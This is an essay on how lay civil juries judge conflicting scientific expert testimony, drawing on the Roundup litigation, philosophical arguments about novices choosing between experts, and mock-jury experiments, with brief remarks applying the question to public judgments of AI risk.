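# How well lay juries judge conflicting scientific experts, and what this suggests about citizens judging AI risk

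## How conflicting experts come before a civil jury

A civil jury is a group of lay people, usually six to twelve, who decide the facts in a lawsuit between private parties. They generally decide whether the defendant is liable and, if so, how much money the plaintiff should receive in damages. Most civil jury trials take place in the United States, where the Seventh Amendment to the Constitution protects the right to one. In England, fewer than 1 percent of civil trials involve a jury. Most of the cases jurors hear are ordinary. Car accidents made up 53 percent of tort trials (trials over wrongful injury) in the 75 most populous American counties in 2001, according to figures the psychologist Edith Greene cites in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*.

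Some verdicts depend on a disputed scientific question, such as whether a chemical caused the plaintiff's cancer or a treatment caused an injury. Each side calls expert witnesses, whom it usually hires and pays itself. The court allows them to give opinions because of their special knowledge. The experts contradict each other, and jurors with no training in the field have to decide which of them is right. Judges have worried about this for more than a century. Learned Hand asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between experts when they needed experts because they lacked the knowledge themselves.

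Citizens judging the risks of artificial intelligence are in a similar position to jurors. Well-credentialed researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems could escape human control, how soon that might happen and which safeguards would work. Few voters can check the technical arguments themselves, yet voters elect the legislators who write the rules. Civil juries have long had to weigh conflicting experts, and researchers have studied them closely, so the juries' record is some evidence of what to expect when ordinary people hear experts disagree about AI.

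### One claim, from filing to verdict

Edwin Hardeman used the weedkiller Roundup from the 1980s until 2012. Early in 2015 he learned he had non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, and in 2016 he sued Monsanto, Roundup's maker, for failing to warn him of the risk. His case is a toxic tort, a claim that a harmful substance injured someone. The main facts below come from *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the result.

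Scientific authorities already disagreed about glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer. The two agencies disagree partly because they addressed different questions. IARC's reviewers considered whether glyphosate can cause cancer under some circumstances, and did not estimate the risk at the doses people actually encounter. But after IARC's classification, regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere also reported that the evidence does not show that glyphosate causes cancer.

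About 5,000 people had brought similar claims in federal court. A judicial panel sent them all to Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, and Hardeman's became the first to go to trial. Chhabria split the scientific dispute into general causation, which is whether a substance can cause a disease at all, and specific causation, which is whether it caused this person's disease. He took general causation first, in *In re Roundup Prods. Liab. Litig* (2018), asking whether a reasonable jury could conclude that glyphosate causes this lymphoma at exposures people realistically experience. If not, every plaintiff's case would fail.

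Lawyers on both sides choose their own experts, and many look for experts who will take a firm position. The law professor Daniel Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, quotes a judge's summary of a survey in which 84 percent of lawyers said an expert's adamancy was an important consideration in choosing one. In the same survey, 64 percent of experts thought willingness to draw firm conclusions mattered for getting hired. So the experts in a courtroom probably disagree more, and are more certain, than experts picked at random from their profession would be.

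Before jurors hear an expert, the judge screens the testimony for reliability, a task that lawyers call gatekeeping. The standard comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court decision of 1993 in the litigation over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Under *Daubert* a judge may consider whether the expert's theory or technique is testable, whether it has been through peer review and publication, what its error rate is, and whether other scientists generally accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets out the formal conditions. In its current wording, in force since December 1, 2023, the side that calls a qualified expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

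- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Capra, who served as reporter to the committee that drafted the amendment, explains that many judges had been waving through experts with thin data or misapplied methods and leaving the jury to discount them. The 2023 wording makes clear that the judge must decide those points. The committee's stated reason was that jurors may lack the specialized knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods, or to notice when a conclusion outruns them. That is an empirical claim about jurors, and researchers have tested it. (Whether judges do better is a separate question, since few of them trained as scientists.)

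Hardeman's experts narrowly passed the screening under the older wording. Three of them offered opinions on general causation, drawing on studies of human populations, animals and cells. Chhabria found significant problems in their analyses and called admissibility a "very close question", but let them testify. For specific causation, Hardeman's experts used differential diagnosis, in which the physician lists every plausible cause of the disease, rules out those the evidence does not support, and picks the most likely of the rest. They had to address two alternative explanations. At least 70 percent of these lymphomas have no known cause, and Hardeman had carried hepatitis C, an established cause, for 25 to 40 years.

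Other plaintiffs' cases ended at this stage. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, according to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, the trial judge excluded the opinion of the plaintiff's only causation expert, an oncologist who had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause of the cancer. The plaintiff had no other evidence of causation, so Monsanto won without a trial. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in August 2025. Many other claims settle. So juries mostly see disputes in which the judge admitted the expert evidence and the parties did not settle, and these are likely to be harder than average.

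At trial, the lawyer who called an expert first conducts direct examination, asking about the expert's qualifications, methods and conclusions. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the expert, looking for gaps, contradictions and bias. In Hardeman's case, Monsanto had asked for a trial in two phases, with the first limited to medical causation. Hardeman's experts testified that glyphosate caused his lymphoma. Monsanto's experts testified that little evidence links glyphosate to cancer in humans, and that his lymphoma more likely came from hepatitis C or had no identifiable cause.

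Much of the scientific disagreement was about which human studies to trust. Monsanto relied on the Agricultural Health Study, in which government researchers followed about 57,000 people and found no statistically significant association between glyphosate and the lymphoma, and no rise in cases with more days of exposure. Hardeman's experts gave it less weight, arguing that it measured exposure badly. An epidemiologist employed by Monsanto had predicted the same flaw years before the results came out. The experts preferred case-control studies, in which researchers compare the past exposures of people with and without the disease. A known weakness of these studies is that sick people may search their memories harder and so report more exposure. The experts replied that such a bias should have produced links between glyphosate and other cancers as well, and the studies showed none.

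An attentive lay person can understand all of this, though not easily, and the jurors also had to apply a legal standard to it. In most civil cases the plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. If the jurors find the two sides exactly balanced, the defendant wins.

In a toxic tort case, suppose exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by a factor RR. Of every RR cases among exposed people, one would have happened anyway, so the chance that exposure caused any particular case is (RR − 1)/RR. That chance is one third at RR = 1.5 and one half at RR = 2, so the population figure alone meets the preponderance standard only when RR is above 2. The calculation assumes that the association is causal and that the plaintiff resembles the average exposed person. Monsanto stressed on appeal that Hardeman's experts had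 no study with an adjusted odds ratio (roughly the same as RR for a rare disease) above 2.0. The appeals judges declined to require that number, partly because experts can also use evidence about the individual patient.

Chhabria then told the jurors that they could accept or reject any expert opinion in light of the witness's education and experience, the reasons given and the other evidence (district court, *Pretrial Order No. 108*, 2019). When judging any witness, they could also consider manner, bias and any interest in the outcome. They had heard that IARC had reached one conclusion and the EPA and two European agencies the other. Chhabria told them not to defer to any of these bodies, whose conclusions were "not a substitute for your own independent assessment of the evidence". They could not do outside research, even in a dictionary. They would have no transcript, but they could ask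 to have testimony read back. Their verdict had to be unanimous.

The jury found that Roundup had been a "substantial factor" in causing Hardeman's cancer. In the second phase, the jurors used a verdict form with yes-or-no questions to decide whether Hardeman had proved by a preponderance of the evidence that the design was defective, that the warnings were insufficient, and that Monsanto was negligent. They also had to determine his losses and decide whether he had shown by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that he was entitled to punitive damages, which serve to punish the defendant. The jury awarded about $5.3 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages. Chhabria cut the punitive damages to $20 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the reduced judgment in 2021.

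A plaintiff could not bring the same failure-to-warn claim today. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that federal pesticide law bars such claims when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Claims about the product's design may survive, according to a plaintiff's lawyer cited in *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller* (Whitehurst, 2026). The ruling did not resolve the scientific disagreement.

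### Deferring, reading cues and reasoning on the merits

The verdict form had no space for reasons, so it doesn't show how Hardeman's jurors chose between the experts. They could have done so in at least three ways. A juror who defers accepts an expert's conclusion without assessing the reasons for it. A juror who relies on cues judges the expert by outward signs such as credentials, fee, confidence or manner. A juror who reasons on the merits assesses the content of the testimony, for instance by asking whether a study that measured exposure badly can show that glyphosate is safe.

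When experts disagree, a juror who defers still has to choose which expert to defer to, and will probably use cues to choose. Some cues are relevant, such as an expert's financial interest, which is a fair reason for caution. Chhabria's instructions allowed jurors to consider both interest and manner. The worry is that jurors will rely on cues instead of the content of the testimony. The legal scholar Valerie Hans (2025) writes in *Juries Judging Science* that trials encourage slow, deliberate thinking, but when testimony becomes confusing, jurors may fall back on quick intuition and superficial signs of credibility.

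How well jurors reason is separate from whether they reach the right answer. Someone who trusts the better-dressed witness will sometimes be right, and someone who works patiently through the epidemiology will sometimes be wrong. A competent juror needs sensitivity to quality, which means giving sound evidence more weight than flawed evidence. Doubt alone doesn't show this skill, because a juror who distrusts every hired expert equally will reject good science along with bad.

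### Why competence is hard to measure

In most cases, we cannot measure how often juries are right because the correct answer is not known. After the Hardeman trial, Chhabria wrote, in a passage that Hans quotes, that "the metaphorical jury is still out" on whether glyphosate causes the lymphoma, and that the trial had shown credible evidence on both sides. Juries in Roundup cases have found for both plaintiffs and the company. The latest example is a unanimous Missouri verdict for the company, reported in High Plains Journal's *Monsanto wins unanimous jury verdict in first Roundup trial since Supreme Court* (2026). Opposite verdicts do not prove that either jury was wrong, since the plaintiffs, their exposures and the testimony differ from trial to trial.

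Even a jury that understood the science perfectly would reach some wrong verdicts, because the preponderance standard requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. If the evidence in ten cases makes each claim 60 percent likely, such a jury finds for the plaintiff all ten times and is wrong, on average, in four. A verdict can also depend on nonscientific questions, such as whether a witness told the truth about how often he sprayed.

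Researchers therefore use substitutes for the missing answer key.

| Yardstick | What researchers do | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Show mock jurors (research participants in a simulated trial) either sound evidence or the same evidence with a deliberate defect, and compare their verdicts | The researchers know which evidence is bad, and random assignment isolates its effect | Many simulations leave out cross-examination or deliberation, or use students, and nobody's money is at stake |
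| Comprehension tests | Quiz jurors on what the experts said | The questions have right answers | A juror may understand enough to decide fairly and still fail the quiz, or pass it and trust the wrong expert |
| Judges' opinions | Ask the presiding judge how he or she would have decided the same case | Judge and jury saw the same real trial | The judge may be wrong too, so agreement can mean a shared mistake |
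| Physicians' reviews | Have doctors rate the care in malpractice cases, and compare their ratings with the outcomes | The reviewers have the expertise that jurors lack | Doctors disagree with one another, and they judge from records instead of testimony |
| Later science | Compare verdicts with what scientists eventually concluded | It comes closest to the truth about general causation | It arrives late or never, rarely settles specific causation, and includes evidence the jury could not have heard |

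Each of these measures also depends on how much understanding a fair verdict requires. Hans argues that jurors need only understand the testimony well enough to apply it to the facts of the case, and that they should be compared with the judge who would otherwise decide it. On that view, jurors can be competent while understanding much less than an epidemiologist. Someone who cares chiefly about whether verdicts match the truth will consider the judge too low a standard, and will give more weight to whether jurors notice planted flaws and whether later science supports their verdicts.

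To learn how jurors reason, researchers have to interview them or listen to their deliberations. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, point out that jurors' later accounts, even when sincere, are imperfect reconstructions, and that jurors are poor at reporting what swayed them. Recordings would be better evidence, but federal law and most states' laws forbid taping deliberations. In recent decades, a few deliberations have been filmed for television, but only one research team has been allowed to record any. It filmed fifty civil juries in one Arizona county.

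## Can a non-expert rationally choose between two experts?

Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that jurors could choose well between experts even in principle. The doubt goes back to Learned Hand's question of 1901, which can be set out as an argument:

- Courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge that the disputed question requires.
- When two experts contradict each other, the jurors must decide which of them is right.
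- Deciding which expert is right takes the very knowledge that the jurors lack.
- So jurors cannot competently decide between experts.

Hans quotes Hand as saying that each expert speaks from an experience "confessedly foreign in kind" to the jurors' own. A common response is that jurors can at least judge which witness is more credible. Michael Saks (2023), a psychologist and law professor, calls that "more of an illusion than a solution", because jurors still cannot tell how much of what they hear is accurate.

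The claim that choosing between experts requires an expert's knowledge is the most questionable step in the argument. People choose between doctors, and between mechanics, without being able to do either job, though it is less clear whether they choose well.

In *Expertise on Trial* (2018), the legal scholar James Dillon presents a hypothetical case adapted from a Supreme Court dispute. Bob, a 37-year-old electrician, has lung cancer. He is a chain smoker, and the disease runs in his family. For 18 years he also worked around polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals found in electrical transformers. Most scientists do not believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans. Two tenured professors of medicine think PCBs could have caused Bob's cancer, and cite studies of mice and a reinterpretation of data on human populations. Two other doctors, equally well credentialed, read the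 same studies and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Brewer's case that the choice is arbitrary

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer defended Hand's pessimism at length in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Brewer argues that it has an intellectual requirement too, so a verdict is legitimate only if the people who reached it had non-arbitrary grounds for their findings of fact. Dillon explains the idea with a court that flips a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red or green. The coin would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept the verdict even when it was right.

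Brewer considers four ways in which Bob's jurors might choose, and rejects them all. They could second-guess the experts by working out for themselves what the mouse studies prove. Brewer dismisses this quickly because he assumes that non-experts cannot understand the experts' arguments. They could also apply general rules of good reasoning, such as checking whether an expert contradicts himself. This sometimes works, but Brewer thinks lay people would recognise only a small share of experts' errors this way. They would usually miss a mistake in a complex statistical analysis.

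They could also go by demeanour, but Brewer sees no reason to think that a persuasive manner has any connection with being right. That leaves credentials, including an expert's reputation among other experts, and Brewer finds two problems with these. First, jurors would need to know whose recognition counts, so they would have to rely on a further group of experts, and then on another group to vouch for that one. Second, the two sides' credentials are often about equal. Dillon thinks the first problem is tolerable in practice, since people accept well-known universities and journals as signs of expertise. The second is harder to overcome. Hans and Saks (2018) point out in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that lawyers on both sides can look for witnesses with impressive credentials. When both succeed, credentials do little to help jurors choose between the experts.

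Brewer concludes that when the experts are sincere and about equally well credentialed, a non-expert will on average do no better than chance. His argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because even weak signs of which expert is right can improve on chance. Suppose that in one trial out of ten the mistaken expert makes a blunder that jurors recognise, that the other expert never makes one, and that jurors guess in the remaining nine trials. They would then be right 55 percent of the time. Experiments are needed to find out whether jurors do better than chance, and by how much. They can't settle whether 55 percent would satisfy intellectual due process, which is a question about legitimacy.

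Brewer would give the decision to someone with both the legal authority to decide and a command of the basic tools of scientific analysis. Dillon replies that no individual can be an expert in every science that comes to court. He would instead add a staff of scientists to the federal courts. They would decide some scientific questions before trial and testify at trial, where jurors would still have to decide how far to believe them.

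### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less pessimistic about the same problem. He accepts that a novice usually cannot check an expert's reasons, but argues that the novice may still have good evidence that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five places to look for such evidence.

The first is the experts' arguments. A juror who understands the premises and sees that they support the conclusion has what Goldman calls direct justification. He thinks this is hard for novices to get. Indirect justification comes from watching how the dispute goes. Suppose the defence experts object that the mice received far larger doses than any electrician would, and that the population studies did not account for smoking. Bob's experts answer neither objection, while the defence experts answer every point put to them. A juror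 who can't tell whether the objections are sound can still reasonably take this pattern as a sign that the defence experts know more.

This is a weak sign. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only that the witness was well coached, and he cites Brewer's point that manner is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it. Courtroom experts also answer lawyers' questions rather than debating each other freely, so an objection may go unanswered because no lawyer asked about it.

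A juror can also look at what third parties think of the experts' competence. Goldman includes credentials, because a university that grants a degree certifies that the holder has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. In Bob's case, comparing credentials produces the tie that worried Brewer. Credentials can also mislead when a whole profession is less expert than its diplomas imply, a charge that the psychologist Robyn Dawes made against mental health professionals.

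Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. If a transformer manufacturer had funded one side's research and a public agency had funded the other's, Bob's jurors would have a fair reason to trust the agency's research more. The expert witnesses' fees are less useful for choosing between them, since both sides usually pay their experts. Jurors would also struggle to detect a bias shared by an entire field, for example if toxicologists routinely overstated their findings to attract funding.

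Goldman thinks past track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can check some of an expert's old answers, he argues, because those answers become obvious with time. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A toxicologist who had repeatedly warned about workplace chemicals, and whose warnings had later proved right, would deserve extra trust from Bob's jurors. But evidence about carcinogens can take decades to arrive, and it may never become obvious whether PCBs caused one man's tumour. Jurors also depend on the lawyers to bring out an expert's record, since, as Goldman concedes, they cannot look it up themselves.

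### When more experts add more evidence

The remaining source on Goldman's list is agreement from other experts. Goldman shows that if most toxicologists side with the defence, how much reason this gives Bob's jurors to do the same depends on how the toxicologists came to agree.

Let H be the hypothesis that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans, and suppose that an expert, X, believes H. How far this should move a juror depends on a ratio:

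P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If those probabilities are 80 and 40 percent, the ratio is 2, and a juror who started at even odds should now think H about 67 percent likely. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the juror multiplies by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y ran a separate study and is as reliable as X, this ratio is also 2, and the probability of H rises to 80 percent. If Y believes whatever X believes, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 67 percent, even with a hundred more such followers. Y's agreement also leaves the probability unchanged if Y sometimes disagrees with X but is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

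An additional expert adds support only if they had some chance of catching the first one's mistake. Running separate experiments or critically reviewing the first expert's reasoning would provide that chance. Goldman thinks novices can often assume some independence among scientists, because scientists criticise each other's work. But he would not advise a novice to side with creationists if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists.

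In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. Intuitively, followers who know something about the field may have chosen their leader well, in which case their choice is some evidence in the leader's favour.

Counting the experts on each side is even less useful in a courtroom, because lawyers choose the witnesses. If even a few toxicologists blame PCBs for lung cancer, Bob's lawyer can probably find two who will testify to it, whether or not it is true. The ratio for each witness is then close to 1. Jurors would learn much more from knowing how many toxicologists outside the courtroom agree, and why.

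### Education or deference

In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller argued that courts had not settled what expert testimony is for. An expert might educate jurors until they can reason about the evidence themselves, or might ask them to defer and adopt the expert's conclusion. Allen and Miller preferred education, because a trial is supposed to leave the decision to jurors who understand the evidence, and a juror who defers in effect lets the witness decide.

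Their position challenges Hand's premise. Jurors who lack the necessary knowledge when the trial begins may have enough by the end. Bob's jurors need to learn only why the effect of a large dose on a mouse may poorly predict the effect of a small one on an electrician, which a good teacher can explain in an afternoon without teaching them toxicology. Chhabria's instruction to Hardeman's jurors to make their own assessment assumes that such teaching can succeed.

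Explaining the evidence to jurors works less well when an expert's judgment depends on long practice, as when two pathologists look at the same tissue slide and see different things. Jurors can also mistake a clear explanation for a correct one. *Evaluating Expert Witnesses*, a guide from Louisiana State University, describes this as a technique. The expert first convinces jurors that they understand the technical issues, and can then convince them that they are deciding independently when they are only agreeing with the expert. This is harder when both sides have experts who teach well, because jurors hear from the second what the first left out.

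Allen and Miller's two options also leave out the reasoned trust that Goldman describes. Jurors who don't fully understand the science can still do more than take a toxicologist's word for it. They can accept her conclusion because her rivals never answered her objections and because independent researchers agree with her.

### Asking what scientists believe

The law professor Edward Cheng proposes in *The Consensus Rule* (2022) that courts change the question they put to jurors. Jurors now decide whether drug A causes disease X. Under his proposal, they would instead decide whether the scientific community believes that it does. Both sides could still call their own experts.

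Cheng argues that this suits lay people's abilities better and would lead to more accurate decisions. A juror who cannot evaluate a reanalysis of population data can probably understand a survey of toxicologists or a statement from a professional society. The new question would also reduce the advantage lawyers gain by picking unusual experts. Bob would probably lose if jurors were asked this question, however convincing his two professors were, because most scientists do not share their view.

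But some questions have no settled answer for jurors to report. Hans and Saks quote a prominent judge who described having to resolve disputes between respected scientists "in areas where there is no scientific consensus". There may be only a handful of studies on a recently introduced chemical, and researchers who have studied a question for years can remain divided, as they are over the risks of AI. If the court treats the absence of consensus as a failure of proof, defendants win every case that comes to trial before the science is settled, including those in which later research would have supported the plaintiff. If it lets jurors fall back on their own judgment, they must again choose between experts without the knowledge to evaluate them, which is the problem Hand described.

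Even a firm scientific consensus would leave much of a toxic tort case undecided. Scientists may agree on whether glyphosate can cause lymphoma, but they have no shared view on whether it caused Edwin Hardeman's.

Scientists and courts may also require different amounts of evidence. Brewer argued in his doctoral thesis, *Valuing Reasons*, that a non-expert who defers to science must still judge how much confidence in it the law requires. Toxicologists may think it 60 percent likely that a chemical causes cancer and still decline to say they believe it does. But 60 percent is enough under the preponderance standard. Cheng's question would therefore need careful wording to avoid replacing the law's burden of proof with the scientists' own.

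The sociologist Robert Evans objects that the rule depends on conditions courts cannot take for granted, so jurors would be much less competent at the new task than Cheng expects. Evans also opposes Cheng's plan to drop the hearing at which judges screen experts, because more poor or irrelevant testimony might then reach the jury. He would keep the hearing and have judges use the consensus question there to decide who may testify and how much weight the testimony should carry.

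### How much a juror needs to understand

Hand treats the relevant knowledge as something jurors either have or lack. Hans holds that they need only enough of it to decide the case, and cites the legal sociologist Richard Lempert's account of a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry appeared to mystify the jurors. Lempert nevertheless found their preferred verdicts, with one exception, "eminently sensible", because a fair outcome did not seem to require a scientist's understanding. This was his own assessment, and there was no known correct verdict to check it against. Jurors in a trade secrets case may have to decide whether a company kept a process confidential and whether a rival obtained it improperly, and they can often answer both questions from evidence about what people did.

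Similar questions can decide toxic tort trials. Hans and Saks note that opposing experts sometimes agree on which fact would settle the matter, leaving jurors to decide whether it is true. If every expert in Bob's case accepted that only heavy, regular contact with PCBs could be dangerous, the verdict might depend on how often he put his bare hands into transformer fluid. His co-workers could testify about that, and jurors could decide whether to believe them without knowing any toxicology.

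When the experts disagree about whether the chemical can cause the disease at all, jurors need to understand more of the science. The jurors in Hardeman had to decide whether the Agricultural Health Study had measured exposure too badly to be trusted. They could do that without knowing how to design such a study, but they had to understand why bad measurement can hide a real effect.

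## Mock trials on what persuades jurors: content, credentials and payment

Brewer assumed that jurors who cannot follow the science must go by an expert's credentials or manner. Psychologists have tested this by staging trials for mock jurors, changing a few things about an expert and keeping the rest of the case the same. Real jurors often hear experts from both sides. In a survey of 529 civil trials cited in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), experts testified in 86 percent, and in 57 percent the two sides' experts came from the same general field.

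### Two routes to persuasion

Much of this research draws on a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, and separately Shelly Chaiken, developed in the 1980s. They argued that a message can persuade people by two routes. On the central route, people examine the arguments, and good arguments persuade them more than bad ones. On the peripheral route, they take shortcuts, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise, the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments.

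People take the central route only if they are both motivated and able to examine the arguments. In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague demonstrated the effect of motivation with a message in favour of comprehensive exams for college seniors, which they attributed to either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or a high-school class. Listeners with no personal stake in the exams found the message much more persuasive when it was attributed to the Commission. Those with a stake judged it by the quality of its arguments, and the source made no difference.

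Jurors presumably want to reach a fair verdict, so Cooper and colleagues were more interested in their ability to follow testimony than in their motivation. Chaiken and another researcher had found in 1991 that people judged an easy message by its content and a difficult one by the apparent expertise of its source. Cooper's team predicted that jurors would likewise be swayed by an expert's credentials only when the testimony was hard to follow.

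### The PCB trial

The team recruited 54 adults around Princeton, New Jersey, a third of whom had served on a real jury. Each watched an hour-long video of a fictitious lawsuit in which the plaintiff blamed his cancer on PCBs at work. The defence conceded that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the illness. A biochemist testified that they had, and an epidemiologist testified for the defence.

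Cooper and colleagues varied the biochemist's credentials and his language. In half the videos he had degrees from prestigious universities, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a journal. In the other half his degrees came from obscure institutions and he had published much less. He spoke either plainly, describing "liver disease" in animals, or technically, describing "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The two scripts were about equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. The defence expert always had strong credentials and always spoke technically. After the video the jurors gave individual verdicts without discussing the case.

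| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials, technical language | 91% (11 of 12) | 96% |
| Modest credentials, technical language | 64% (10 of 16) | 49% |
| Strong credentials, plain language | 64% (9 of 14) | 53% |
| Modest credentials, plain language | 83% (10 of 12) | 70% |

(The percentages are the published ones. The counts follow from the group sizes and the overall total of 40 votes for the plaintiff, though 10 of 16 is strictly 62.5 percent.)

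The results fit the prediction. Strong credentials raised the plaintiff's share of the vote from 64 to 91 percent when the biochemist spoke technically. When he spoke plainly, credentials made no statistically significant difference, and the plaintiff did slightly better when the biochemist's credentials were weaker.

But the verdicts are much weaker evidence than the paper implies. Cooper and colleagues reported that the difference between 91 and 64 percent was highly significant, with a p-value of 0.001 on Fisher's exact test. On the counts in the table, the same test gives about 0.18, which means that if credentials had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this extreme in nearly one experiment in five. The probability estimates show a clearer pattern, but the researchers assigned people to the four versions in 19 small groups instead of one by one, so they had fewer than 54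 independent observations.

It is also unclear whether the jurors turned to credentials because they failed to understand. They averaged 7.3 correct answers on ten true-or-false questions, and those who heard the technical version did about as well as the others. The quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference, or jurors may have remembered statements they couldn't evaluate.

Surprisingly, the strongly credentialed expert won 91 percent of the votes when he used jargon and only 64 percent when he spoke plainly. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expect a distinguished scientist to sound difficult, and react badly when he does not. The US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the wider research programme, reported the opposite in a press release (NSF 1995). In it, Joan Hall, a legal scholar on the team, said the most effective witness had strong credentials and used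 simple language. She may have been drawing on the programme's focus groups and other experiments.

The most interesting group for Brewer's argument heard two experts who both had impressive credentials and spoke technically. Brewer expected a non-expert in this position to do no better than chance. Eleven of the 12 jurors chose the plaintiff, whereas coin tosses would have split them about evenly. Something besides credentials must have influenced them, perhaps the arguments or sympathy for a man with cancer. We can't tell whether they chose correctly, because the fictitious case had no right answer. To test jurors' accuracy, researchers have to plant flaws in the evidence.

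### Experts who testify for a living

An expert's fee is another cue that jurors can use without understanding the science. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three experiments on this cue. In the first, mock jurors heard complex scientific testimony in a civil case from an expert whose fee and credentials varied. In the second, the expert always had strong credentials, and the researchers varied his fee and how often he had testified before. Jurors saw experts who were highly paid and testified frequently as hired guns, and neither liked nor believed them.

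In the third experiment, jurors heard either technical or straightforward testimony. The hired-gun effect appeared again and was most likely when the testimony was hard to follow. This matches the PCB results, except that here the cue counted against the expert.

Goldman's point about interests implies that it is reasonable to distrust a well-paid regular witness. But if both experts are well-paid regulars and the jury disbelieves both, it has to find for the defendant, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. A judge could try to avoid this problem by appointing an expert whom neither side picked, but according to NSF, Cooper's team found that a court-appointed expert did not automatically influence jurors more than the parties' own experts did.

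### Jurors who discounted what they could not follow

Some critics of the jury fear that jurors will be overawed by statistics they do not understand. Shari Diamond and Jonathan Casper tested this in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992) with a far larger sample of 1,022 people called for jury service in Cook County, Illinois. Of those they invited, 91 percent agreed to take part.

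The jurors watched a 75-minute video of a price-fixing case, including cross-examination. A road builder was suing two suppliers of crushed rock that had illegally agreed on a price, and the jurors had to decide only how much money he had lost. His expert put the loss at $490,000, and the defendants' expert put it at $35,000.

One expert used a statistical model to project, from the pattern of the plaintiff's past prices, what they would have been without the conspiracy. The other used a yardstick, comparing the plaintiff with a similar road builder in another state where nobody had fixed prices. Jurors could follow the yardstick more easily, though its accuracy depended on how similar the two companies were. Half the jurors saw the statistician testify for the plaintiff, and the rest saw him testify for the defendants. If statistics overawed jurors, awards should have been higher when he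 testified for the plaintiff.

The awards were slightly higher, averaging $216,515 against $200,813, but chance could easily explain the difference. On seven-point scales, jurors rated the statistician as more expert (5.3 against 4.8) but much less clear (3.7 against 4.9), and Diamond and Casper concluded that the two impressions roughly cancelled out. Among jurors who found the two experts about equally clear, the average award was $220,517 with the statistician and $168,223 with the yardstick expert. This comparison is less secure than the main one, because jurors who find statistics clear may also differ from other jurors in other ways.

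Jurors who understood an expert better also found him more persuasive, but the correlations were very weak (0.12 for the statistician and 0.09 for the yardstick expert). This is good evidence against the critics' fear that confusion makes jurors believe an expert, but only slight evidence that jurors penalise experts they don't understand.

The ratings did depend on one irrelevant factor, which side called the expert. Jurors considered each expert more persuasive, knowledgeable, clear and trustworthy when he testified for the plaintiff. Diamond and Casper attribute this to the order of testimony, since the plaintiff's witnesses go first and may influence how jurors interpret the rest.

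### Why the two results may both be right

Cooper's jurors seem to have been impressed by jargon from a distinguished scientist, while Diamond and Casper's jurors marked an expert down for being unclear. Difficult language may make a witness sound more expert but also make his argument harder to accept. Which effect is stronger could depend on his credentials. This fits the PCB trial, where technical language helped the expert with strong credentials and appeared to hurt the one with modest credentials.

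It may also matter whether jurors can follow at least one expert's argument. In the price-fixing case, one expert always offered a comparison that lay people could follow. When Cooper's biochemist spoke technically, so did his opponent, and jurors who understood neither had little to go on except cues such as his credentials. When he spoke plainly, they had one argument they could follow, and his credentials stopped mattering. If this is right, jurors will do worst when neither expert explains himself well. To test this, researchers would have to vary both experts' clarity and credentials, with many more than a dozen jurors in each group.

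Chance is a simpler explanation, since the evidence that jargon helps a distinguished expert comes from only 26 people. Where the two studies conflict, Diamond and Casper's deserves more weight because it had a much larger sample, used people who had been called for jury service, and included cross-examination. Cross-examination matters because a lawyer can make the witness explain what hepatomegaly is, which Cooper's jurors never heard anyone do.

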